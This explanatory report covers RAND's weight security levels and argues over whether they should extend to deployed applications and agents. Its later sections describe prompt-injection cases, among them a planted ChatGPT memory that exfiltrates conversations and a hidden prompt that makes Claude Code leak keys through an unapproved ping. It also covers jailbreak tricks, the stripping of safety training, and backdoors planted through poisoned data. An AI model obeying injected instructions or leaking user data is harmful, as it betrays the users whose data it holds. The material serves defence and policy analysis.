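# Protecting AI model weights from theft and securing deployed AI applications and agents

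## What weight security levels cover and what they leave out

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and they encode what the model can do. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers who do not publish their weights have reason to guard them closely. The American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that grade how well a developer protects its weights from theft.

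Most users have no access to the weights and reach the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests and receive answers). People can do harm through these routes without stealing the weights. Specialists disagree about whether the security levels should be expanded to cover such harm or whether other rules should address it.

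### Secret weights and safe use

Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody alters it without authorization, and availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. An intruder who edits the weights so that the model gives wrong answers breaches integrity, and one who wipes the servers breaches availability.

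Each objective applies to a particular asset, and an AI application has many assets besides the weights, such as the user's files, stored passwords and the records of a connected business. An attacker can empty a customer's inbox without learning anything about the weights. Some harm violates none of the three objectives for the developer's own assets. For example, when a paying customer uses a model to write fraudulent letters, the weights remain secret and unaltered and the service runs normally, but the letters harm people who may never have used it.

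Agents add to the number of assets at risk. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act, for example by running code or sending messages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition. The model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its prompts, its memory and the order of its steps. When an agent goes wrong, it may forward a confidential message or delete a folder, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

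Keeping weights secret requires different controls from keeping a running model's use safe. For example, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, protects weights because they are so large. One of RAND's options at SL3 lets researchers run any code they like next to the weights, on a server that can output no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to get out. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, since a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, but a copy one-tenth the size would still take almost three decades. The limit would not stop a stolen password or a piece of malicious code from getting out, because either takes up a few kilobytes at most.

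Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans, limit what users can do with a running model. They depend on the developer controlling the machine that runs it. A thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere can immediately avoid the monitoring and bans, and RAND considers unrestricted abuse "eminently feasible" from that point. The safeguards therefore also depend on the weights staying secret, but keeping the weights secret does not by itself limit what customers can do with the model.

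### How RAND derived the levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the levels, is based on a review of the security literature and interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six people from national security agencies, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

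*Securing AI Model Weights* first sorts attackers' operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money, skill and infrastructure behind them. Each grade includes the abilities of those below it.

| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
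| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-level institution | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
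| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

Next came the means of theft. RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
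- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without such evidence, RAND still listed the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several reported unpublished cases.

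The experts then judged how likely a single operation at each grade would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with commonplace protections. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Getting past physical access controls scores 1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on a minority of the vectors. Because some answers were not numerical, RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion.

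RAND first assigned defences against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. On the scores alone, defences against bribery would begin at SL3 and defences against intruders who slip past the guards at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts to account for how measures interact and the need for a second defence when one fails.

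Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, the top ones of which can run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously. It requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop the majority of the highest-priority attacks that the most capable institutions mount.

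RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures a system would probably need at a minimum. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorized staff can reach them only through interfaces that hinder copying. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output and confidential computing, which protects the weights while the processor is using them. At SL5, all weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network. The number of independent security layers doubles with each step, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5.

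In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later described a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links, but their connectivity would be limited and their software fixed.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance and says they are not meant to be a complete standard or a compliance regime.

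### Where the scope ends

RAND limited its study to theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, which it considered uniquely valuable and comparatively practical to defend. Mimicry includes model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries and tries to work out the weights from the answers, and model distillation, in which the attacker uses the answers to train a second model that behaves like the original. An attacker can do either through an ordinary customer account, and RAND counts both among its 38 attack vectors.

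RAND's scope depends on the attacker's purpose, not on how the attacker gains access. It covers a customer who queries the model to copy it, but not one who queries it to plan a burglary.

RAND's report leaves out several topics that it says developers must also address: the misuse of legitimate APIs, the integrity and availability of the model, the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code, and plans for limiting the damage after a theft. Its list of attack vectors also omits the poisoning of training data and "prompt injection unrelated to code execution", because RAND thought them less likely to form part of a theft. The list does include prompts that cause a model to run an attacker's code, since that code might help the attacker reach the weights.

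A few measures in the benchmarks affect how people use a model. At SL3, a developer monitors and blocks potentially malicious queries and limits how many queries one set of credentials can make. This may also hinder some misuse, but the benchmarks include measures for their value against theft. A developer could tune its filters to catch extraction attempts and still let requests for scam letters through.

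RAND has since extended the scheme from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five grades of attacker and renames the original levels "weight" security levels to keep the two sets apart. Like the 2024 report, it deals with loss of confidentiality. It covers integrity and availability only where they affect confidentiality. The newer scale therefore adds nothing to the 2024 report's coverage of how a developer's models are used.

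### Four risks outside the levels

Abuse of authorized access is harmful use of a model through an account, key or interface that the system accepts as valid. For example, a fraudster might buy an ordinary subscription and have the model write a thousand letters to pensioners that pose as their bank. A stronger login would not prevent this, because the fraudster's login is genuine. If the fraudster used a stolen key instead, the system would still accept the requests as a valid customer's. The developer has to detect the abuse from the content and pattern of the requests, which is difficult because a bank training its staff to recognize scams might ask for very similar letters.

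Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum traces the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In direct injection, a user types the malicious text, so the attack is often an abuse of authorized access. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a web page, file, email or tool result, and the user is usually the victim.

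The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The agent reads the message as part of its normal work and follows the instructions. The attack works only if the agent can see private data, reads content from people the user has no reason to trust, and can send something out. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this particular attack but also makes the agent less useful.

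An integration connects an AI application to another service using stored credentials. An attacker who compromises the integration can do whatever those credentials allow. For example, a sales team might link its AI assistant to its customer database through an add-on from a small software company. An attacker could break into that company, steal the access keys it stores for its clients and download the sales team's records. This attack doesn't require giving the model any malicious text, and the model may not run at all. The two kinds of attack can also combine, because a tool's results go straight into the text that the model works from. The Forum points out that a compromised tool can therefore inject prompts as well as run malicious code.

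RAND's attack vectors include supply chain attacks, but only as routes to the weights through the equipment, code and vendors the developer relies on. An attack through a customer's add-on reaches the customer's data instead.

The last of the four risks comes from internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. RAND lists internal deployment among five environments in which a developer has to protect the weights, and SL3 includes a programme against insider threats. Those measures are meant to stop employees from copying the model, but an employee can also misuse it while the weights stay on their server. For example, an engineer could ask an unreleased model, running without the filters that customers will later face, to find a way into a former employer's payroll system.

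Harm inside an AI developer can occur without bad intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show research to an employee who isn't permitted to see it. The Frontier Model Forum says that agents within an organization can also become insider threats themselves if they take unintended actions.

Preventing these risks also involves more parties than preventing theft. RAND wrote its measures for AI developers to carry out themselves. For agents, the Frontier Model Forum divides the work among the model developer, the deployer who offers the application, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents interact with, and the users, who decide what permissions to grant. The table below lists each risk on the assumption that nobody can steal, copy or mimic the developer's weights.

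| Risk | What the attacker needs | What suffers harm | Who can prevent it | Would a perfect defence against weight theft stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of authorized access | A valid account or key, bought or stolen | People outside the system, such as fraud victims; the key's owner if someone stole it | The developer and deployer, through deployment safeguards; account holders, by guarding their keys | No. The attacker uses the model as a customer and needs no copy. |
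| Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of the model, such as an email address or a web page | The user's data, and any system on which the agent can act | The developer, through training; the deployer and tool suppliers, by restricting what the agent can reach; the user, by granting fewer permissions | No. It would stop only injections that aim at the weights. |
| Compromised integration | Control of a connected service or of its stored credentials | Data and accounts in the connected services | The supplier of the integration; the deployer and user, by vetting it and limiting its access | No. The credentials open other systems, and the model may play no part. |
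| Misuse of an internally deployed model | A job at the developer, or an employee's account | Outside targets, or restricted information within the company | The developer, through internal access rules, monitoring and safeguards | No. The insider runs the model where it already is. |

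## The case for a standard limited to weight theft

The main defenders of a security standard limited to weight theft are Sella Nevo and his co-authors on RAND's 2024 study, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI. They argue, on four grounds, that the theft of weights would do unusual damage and that developers have an unusually good chance of preventing it. Their case doesn't depend on theft being the only danger, or even the most common one.

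| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Weights combine the computing power, data and algorithms spent on a model. Running them takes little more than computing power. | A thief gets most of what the developer paid for. |
| Irreversibility | A thief can copy the weights without limit. The developer can't recall or switch off those copies. | Protection has to come before the theft. |
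| Dependency | Deployment safeguards bind users only while the developer controls every copy. A stolen copy is outside its control. | Safe deployment requires secure weights. |
| Tractability | Weights are very large. Few employees need to read them in full. | Developers can protect weights more easily than their other secrets. |

### What a thief gains

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding such a model from scratch would need the chips, data and know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

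Running a model that takes up terabytes requires a lot of hardware, so a foreign government or a large company would gain more from stealing one than a lone hacker would.

The value argument is less convincing as a reason to protect weights rather than other assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who include Nevo, compare stolen weights with stolen research techniques. Weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", while a training method is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it. However, a good method can improve successive generations of models, which in some respects makes it more valuable than any single model. Focusing on weights therefore has to be justified by the other arguments as well.

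### Why a stolen copy stays out of reach

A developer can revoke a stolen API key, ban a customer or fix a faulty filter, but it cannot recall copied weights. Much of the discussion of this problem is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models have "no undo button", since people can download, copy and pass on the weights indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risks after a release as irreversible.

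Theft differs from publication because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the weights might never reach criminals. But the developer can't count on this and may not know about the theft, since according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer can do nothing about later misuse of the copy. Other attacks can also do permanent harm, as when a hijacked agent forwards a confidential email, but the developer can still update the model or disconnect a tool to protect the next user.

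The dependency argument follows from this loss of control. Stolen weights come without the developer's filters and monitoring, but they include some safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which the thief has to train away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes several experiments that suggest this is easy. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues achieved a similar result with about a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards.

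These experiments used older models, and a related result complicates the argument. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections without stealing its weights. They used the developer's own fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers train the model further. But a developer can screen the training data that customers upload or withdraw the service, and it can do neither for a stolen copy.

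According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that relies on safeguards to justify a release is also assuming that nobody will steal the weights.

### Why weights are easier to defend

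The first three arguments would matter little in practice if nobody could prevent theft. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that developers can prevent it, mainly because the weights are so large. His example is a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, which would take up a few terabytes. Writing them down at one per second would take about 32,000 years. (Brundage says hundreds of thousands of years, which would fit a model about ten times larger.) Copying them over a network cable is much faster, but the developer can limit the cable's speed and what passes through it.

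Brundage also points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Customers send requests and receive answers, and even the company's researchers can do most of their work through an interface.

Other secrets are harder to contain than weights. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and RAND notes that many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Participants in the workshop for RAND's 2026 report said that some of the most important research ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.

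Another advantage of an egress limit is that it doesn't depend on the attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer can compress its answers to customers and set a lower egress limit. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already uses egress limits.

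Compression can help thieves too, by reducing the amount of data they have to transfer out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nevertheless lists strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about whether developers had to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The tractability argument therefore strongly supports the claim that weights are easier to protect than other secrets, but it doesn't establish that a developer can keep out a determined state.

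### Preparing for attacks by states

Defences against the most capable states take years to build. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that even if American national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would be years away from being able to do it. He wants SL5 to be available so that developers or the government can raise security quickly if a model turns out to need it, but he doesn't ask every developer to adopt it now.

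Nevo doubts that companies will invest enough in security on their own. A company suffers only part of the harm when a foreign state compromises its systems, and it may fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. He cites Google DeepMind's plan at the time, which required only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

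He proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would cover software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations, including quarterly mock attacks by government hackers. Work on facilities would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These sites could also house a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection. Full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own them and operate them with companies.

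A smaller effort, the SL5 Task Force, is already under way. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, to help developers activate SL5 at short notice. Its target has since become less ambitious. IST (2025) originally aimed for activation within one to three months of a decision. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, gives six.

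The draft concentrates on measures that developers can't add at the last minute. For example, chip makers need years to develop new security features, so AI developers have to request them early in the design. The draft also includes a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold the weights, which should prevent theft even if other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

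The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Even if the programme stays on schedule, some of the models that most need SL5 could exist before it is ready.

This is a good reason to give defence against states its own programme, but a weaker reason to limit that programme to theft. Nevo's sprint also covers malicious modification and sabotage, and the draft standard is intended to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Neither addresses misuse by paying customers, such as using a model to write scam letters.

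Clarity is a better reason for a narrow scope. RAND observes that general cybersecurity frameworks let each organization set its own requirements, so two organizations can define adequate security very differently. A framework for one type of system can specify concrete measures. This matters when a company's poor security could harm the public, because outsiders need to know what its promises mean. If a developer promises SL3, a regulator can look up which attackers that level is meant to stop and which defences are suggested. A standard that also covered scams and hijacked agents would need many measures that have little to do with how well-funded an attacker is.

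### Whether secrecy will fail anyway

Alec Muffett, a security engineer whose career began in the 1980s, thinks that trying to keep weights secret is a mistake. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he responds to RAND with three examples of failed attempts at control: Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

Unix belonged to the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors gave it to them under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored the conditions and passed copies around. This lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, whose source code is public, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out.

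Muffett expects AI to go the same way. He notes that less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, people were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 PCs. He considers RAND's advice suitable for a staff database but useless for frontier weights. In his view, developers should share their work openly and stay ahead by innovating faster.

Brundage addresses the same doubt about whether secrecy can last, though he doesn't mention Muffett. His main counterexample is the private keys that make secure websites possible. Stolen keys could be worth billions of dollars, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. Few people need access to a key itself, and Brundage thinks developers can treat weights the same way. He adds that states have kept nuclear weapons both secure and ready for use.

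Muffett's examples are only partly comparable to closed models. AT&T gave universities the source code, and record companies sold listeners the music, so both had to stop people from sharing something they already possessed. A customer of a closed model never receives the weights. The history of cryptography supports both men, since the methods spread widely but many keys stayed secret. Brundage expects most algorithmic secrets to spread too, and thinks that protecting a large share of them would cost too much.

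Preventing theft also can't stop a competitor from training a model as good as a secret one and publishing it. Linux was a similar replacement for Unix, and its success didn't depend on anyone stealing AT&T's code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $25 million two years later, even if chips became no cheaper.

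Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage himself wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. But he expected the gap between American and Chinese developers to grow as training became more expensive, as long as the United States kept its export controls on chips. He also doubted that distillation would always be an adequate substitute for theft. He noted that even if the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

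Temporary secrecy can still be valuable. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, a two-year delay would give governments time to prepare. There is less disagreement about harmless models. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public, and Brundage welcomes the benefits of some open releases. Muffett's essay doesn't address what a developer should do with a model that is too dangerous to publish.

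### The limits of a weight security rating

Brundage describes his goal as partial security. He says developers who protect their most capable weights still need "normal security" for things such as user data. On this view, securing the weights is necessary but not sufficient for deploying a dangerous closed model safely.

The language around the levels makes their limited scope easy to miss. RAND defines each level as "a system" that can thwart a certain attacker, and its report is subtitled *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*. In its 2025 comments to the White House, IST called SL5 "the highest current designation for AI security against nation-state attacks". A hospital might reasonably assume that an AI assistant from an SL4 developer will keep patient records safe, although the rating doesn't cover the add-on that stores them.

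RAND also warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organization from its own security needs. A developer might spend its whole security budget on moving from SL3 to SL4 while its customers' agents still follow instructions in strangers' emails. A narrow standard is sound only if nobody treats it as a rating of the whole system's security. Developers would therefore need to say that their ratings cover only weight theft, and report separately on how they protect their applications.

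## The case that weight security levels miss the larger risk

The opposing case is that weight theft is a small part of the danger, so a scale that grades only protection against theft gives developers and regulators the wrong priorities. It combines four claims:

- **Coverage:** the levels leave out most of the ways in which people attack AI systems.
- **Frequency:** the attacks they leave out are the common ones.
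- **Substitution:** an attacker who can use a model often has no need to steal it.
- **Assurance:** people mistake a high level for a guarantee that the whole system is secure.

Most of the people making these claims were not writing about RAND. Much of the case comes from work on agents and AI policy that doesn't discuss the security levels, so applying that work to them is an inference.

### What the levels leave out

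In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) come closest to arguing directly that RAND's coverage is incomplete. They credit RAND's 2024 report with providing a threat model and a defensive framework for confidentiality. They think market pressure takes care of availability, because outages cost companies revenue. But they argue that no equivalent framework maps the threats to integrity or defines security levels for it.

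Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. For example, a subverted coding agent might write exploitable bugs only when it recognizes the software of an American federal contractor. The attacker can do this without access to the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route, and cite Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

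Banerjee and Aarne propose defences that begin with access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider threat programmes, which also make weights harder to steal. But they also want developers to audit training data and test models for hidden behaviour, and those steps do little to keep weights secret.

Weight security levels seem to miss even more of the risk for someone who uses an AI product. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a working draft by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, lists five sources whose misbehaviour can make the whole system misbehave: the model provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the data that users supply, and the outside systems that the model consults. Rescorla gives one short paragraph to break-ins that expose a model's internals. He regards them as the ordinary risk of keeping confidential information on an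 internet-connected system, and concentrates on risks specific to AI.

Users also have to trust the provider with their data, which can be exposed even if the model's weights stay secure. Rescorla notes that people give chatbots medical and financial details that they might not entrust to another online service. The provider can misuse those details or lose them in a breach, and a court can order it to disclose them. In its litigation with the *New York Times*, for instance, OpenAI faced an order to disclose more than 20 million chat logs.

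*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and other organizations, analyses eleven attacks on agents. The attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and does not need to access the model's internals or first break into the trusted software around it.

One attack planted instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. In another attack, a prompt hidden in a code file instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and include them in a "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. The keys left the machine when the command looked up the other computer's address. Claude Code required human approval for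 many commands that could send data out, but not for ping.

Protecting the developer's weights would not have prevented either leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead recommends treating the model as untrusted and having separate software check each action against an explicit policy before the action takes effect. Rescorla similarly advises assuming that the model is as malicious as possible and limiting what it can do. He warns that such limits are only a partial solution. They can stop an agent from forwarding someone's calendar to a stranger, but not a hidden instruction from making it give a bad paper a good review.

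Defenders of the levels can reply that RAND never claimed to cover these attacks. Its report listed what it excluded and called for more work on the other critical components of AI systems. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since worked on one of the omitted topics, the security of agents. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) calls this essential and sets out an agenda for protecting agents from compromise, protecting what users entrust to them, and protecting other systems from malicious agents. It proposes a common reference architecture and a standard test environment for agents, and does not change the security levels for weights.

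This is a good defence of RAND's report, but not of everyone who uses it. A regulator who requires only SL3 has no rule against the ChatGPT or Claude Code leaks, however clearly RAND stated what it left out. The word "most" in the coverage claim is harder to defend, because the count depends on how finely the attacks are divided. RAND found 38 ways to steal weights, and prompt injection could be divided just as finely.

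The reply doesn't settle the other three claims. Frequency and substitution are questions of fact about attackers, and stating exclusions in the report can't stop people who never read it from misunderstanding a level.

### Whether the omitted attacks are the common ones

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of AI Now, an American research institute, call prompt injection "a common exploit tactic". They demonstrated it on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, turning the agents against users who had asked them to check outside code for security problems. They conclude that any use of an agent probably offers some way to compromise it. But they don't count attacks, and their exploit was a proof of concept, so their work is better evidence that agents are vulnerable than that criminals often exploit them.

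*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes its eleven attacks as representative and uses them to illustrate established security principles. All eleven sent information somewhere it should not have gone. The examples are useful for designing defences, but a selection of cases can't show how common such attacks are.

Rescorla does give an example from ordinary use. In 2025, a researcher found 18 scientific papers on a preprint site with hidden prompts meant to manipulate reviewers' AI tools, including instructions to give only a positive review. Rescorla says it is unclear how well the attempts worked.

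By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That fits the claim that weight theft is less frequent, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Prompt injection may also go unreported because victims don't notice it, so both figures are probably too low by unknown amounts.

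Theft could still be the larger risk even if the omitted attacks are far more common, because risk depends on how much damage an attack does as well as how often it happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers hijack 10,000 email agents a year and each victim loses $1,000, for a total of $10 million a year. If a theft of weights happened once every 20 years, it would be the larger risk as long as it did more than $200 million of damage.

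The frequency of attacks matters more to a company choosing an AI assistant, because a hijacked assistant would harm the company directly, while a stolen model would mainly harm the developer and the public.

### Whether attackers need to steal the model

Rescorla makes the strongest case for substitution, though he doesn't direct it at the levels. He argues that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. Users can often get around a developer's refusals and filters with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. Some jailbreaks simply rewrite the request as a poem. Another asks the model to describe a persuasive character in a novel and then write the phishing email he would send. Rescorla expects attackers and defenders to keep countering each other for the near future, if not indefinitely.

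If a developer's safeguards hold, the attacker can switch to an open-weight model. Its safeguards are as easy to remove as those of a stolen copy, and uncensored versions of popular models are widely available. The attacker must supply the computing power and accept somewhat worse results. Rescorla reports that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically lagged the leading closed models by about six months to a year. By some measurements, two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, are competitive on some tasks.

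A competitor that wants its own model can try distillation. Anthropic reported unauthorized distillation by several Chinese companies, including more than 3 million exchanges by Moonshot AI. Rescorla compares this with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025. Moonshot's total would be about 0.15 percent of one such day, and the companies made detection harder by using proxy networks and adding innocent queries. Distillation can therefore replace a break-in, but the security levels don't leave it out, since RAND counts it as a form of mimicry.

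Whether an attacker needs the weights depends on the goal.

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker can do without theft | What stolen weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Write scam letters | Use an ordinary account or an open-weight model | Very little |
| Read a company's email | Hijack an agent that has access to it | Nothing, because the weights don't contain the email |
| Build a rival model | Distil an approximation from the original's answers | The original model, ready to run |
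| Use a dangerous ability that only the best closed models have | Try to jailbreak the closed model, or wait for an open-weight one to catch up | The ability itself, without filters or monitoring |

The case for weight security levels is strongest when a dangerous ability exists only in closed models. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had early access to the model. Criminals without that access could not buy a subscription, so stealing the weights would have given them a new ability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also distribute an unrestricted version widely, which would give the ability to people who could not have stolen the weights themselves.

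Rescorla thinks such an advantage won't last. Researchers have already demonstrated similar cyber abilities in open-weight models, and open models keep improving. He therefore wants policymakers to focus on the consequences of misuse, for example by securing the software of hospitals and power networks and restricting the materials needed for chemical and biological weapons.

The substitution claim is convincing for fraud and other tasks that open-weight models already do well. It is much weaker for abilities that only closed models have, and those are the main reason for protecting weights against states. A delay of six months to a year could give hospitals and power companies time to repair their software, and a theft would shorten that time.

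### Whether people mistake a level for general assurance

Descriptions of the levels often drop the word "weight". Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as "a security posture for AI systems". The talk *Security*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls RAND's grades "the AI security levels". A summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says most AI labs are "only at Security Level 2-3", which sounds like a rating of the whole company.

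Similar wording appears in accounts of company policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, quotes the phrase "security standards such as RAND SL 2, RAND SL 3, and RAND SL 4", although RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard. A companion document, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), describes a framework that pairs indicators of misuse risk with a recommended security level based on RAND's scale. A reader could easily conclude that this level protects against misuse by customers, but its main purpose is to prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

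These examples show loose wording, but none shows a buyer or regulator relying on a security level for more than it covers. Some also make clear elsewhere that they are about model weights. The FAR.AI speaker limits the talk to closed model weights, and the forum post has "model weights" in its title.

Company policies offer evidence against the assurance claim. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and treats weight security and deployment safeguards as separate components. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also gives each its own heading, both in the section on misuse and in the one on AI research and misalignment. Developers who separate the two evidently don't think a security level covers everything.

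People outside the companies may still give a numbered level such as SL3 too much weight, because it looks unusually precise next to other commitments, which are hard to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had complied. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 percent, three times the median.

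## The case for one framework covering weights and applications

A single framework could also cover both weight security and application security, with one organization responsible for the whole system. Few people have argued for this in detail, so the case has to be pieced together from proposals for AI security standards and from laws and codes that already cover both.

### Why the two subjects are hard to separate

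An attacker who wants a copy of a model can start anywhere that might lead to it, such as an employee's email account, a code library or an agent with access to the company's servers. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by researchers at the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organizations, therefore recommends a "holistic scope" for standards. It argues that attackers can easily get around a strong defence in one part of a system by going through another. It also warns that separate controls can create false confidence if nobody checks how they work together.

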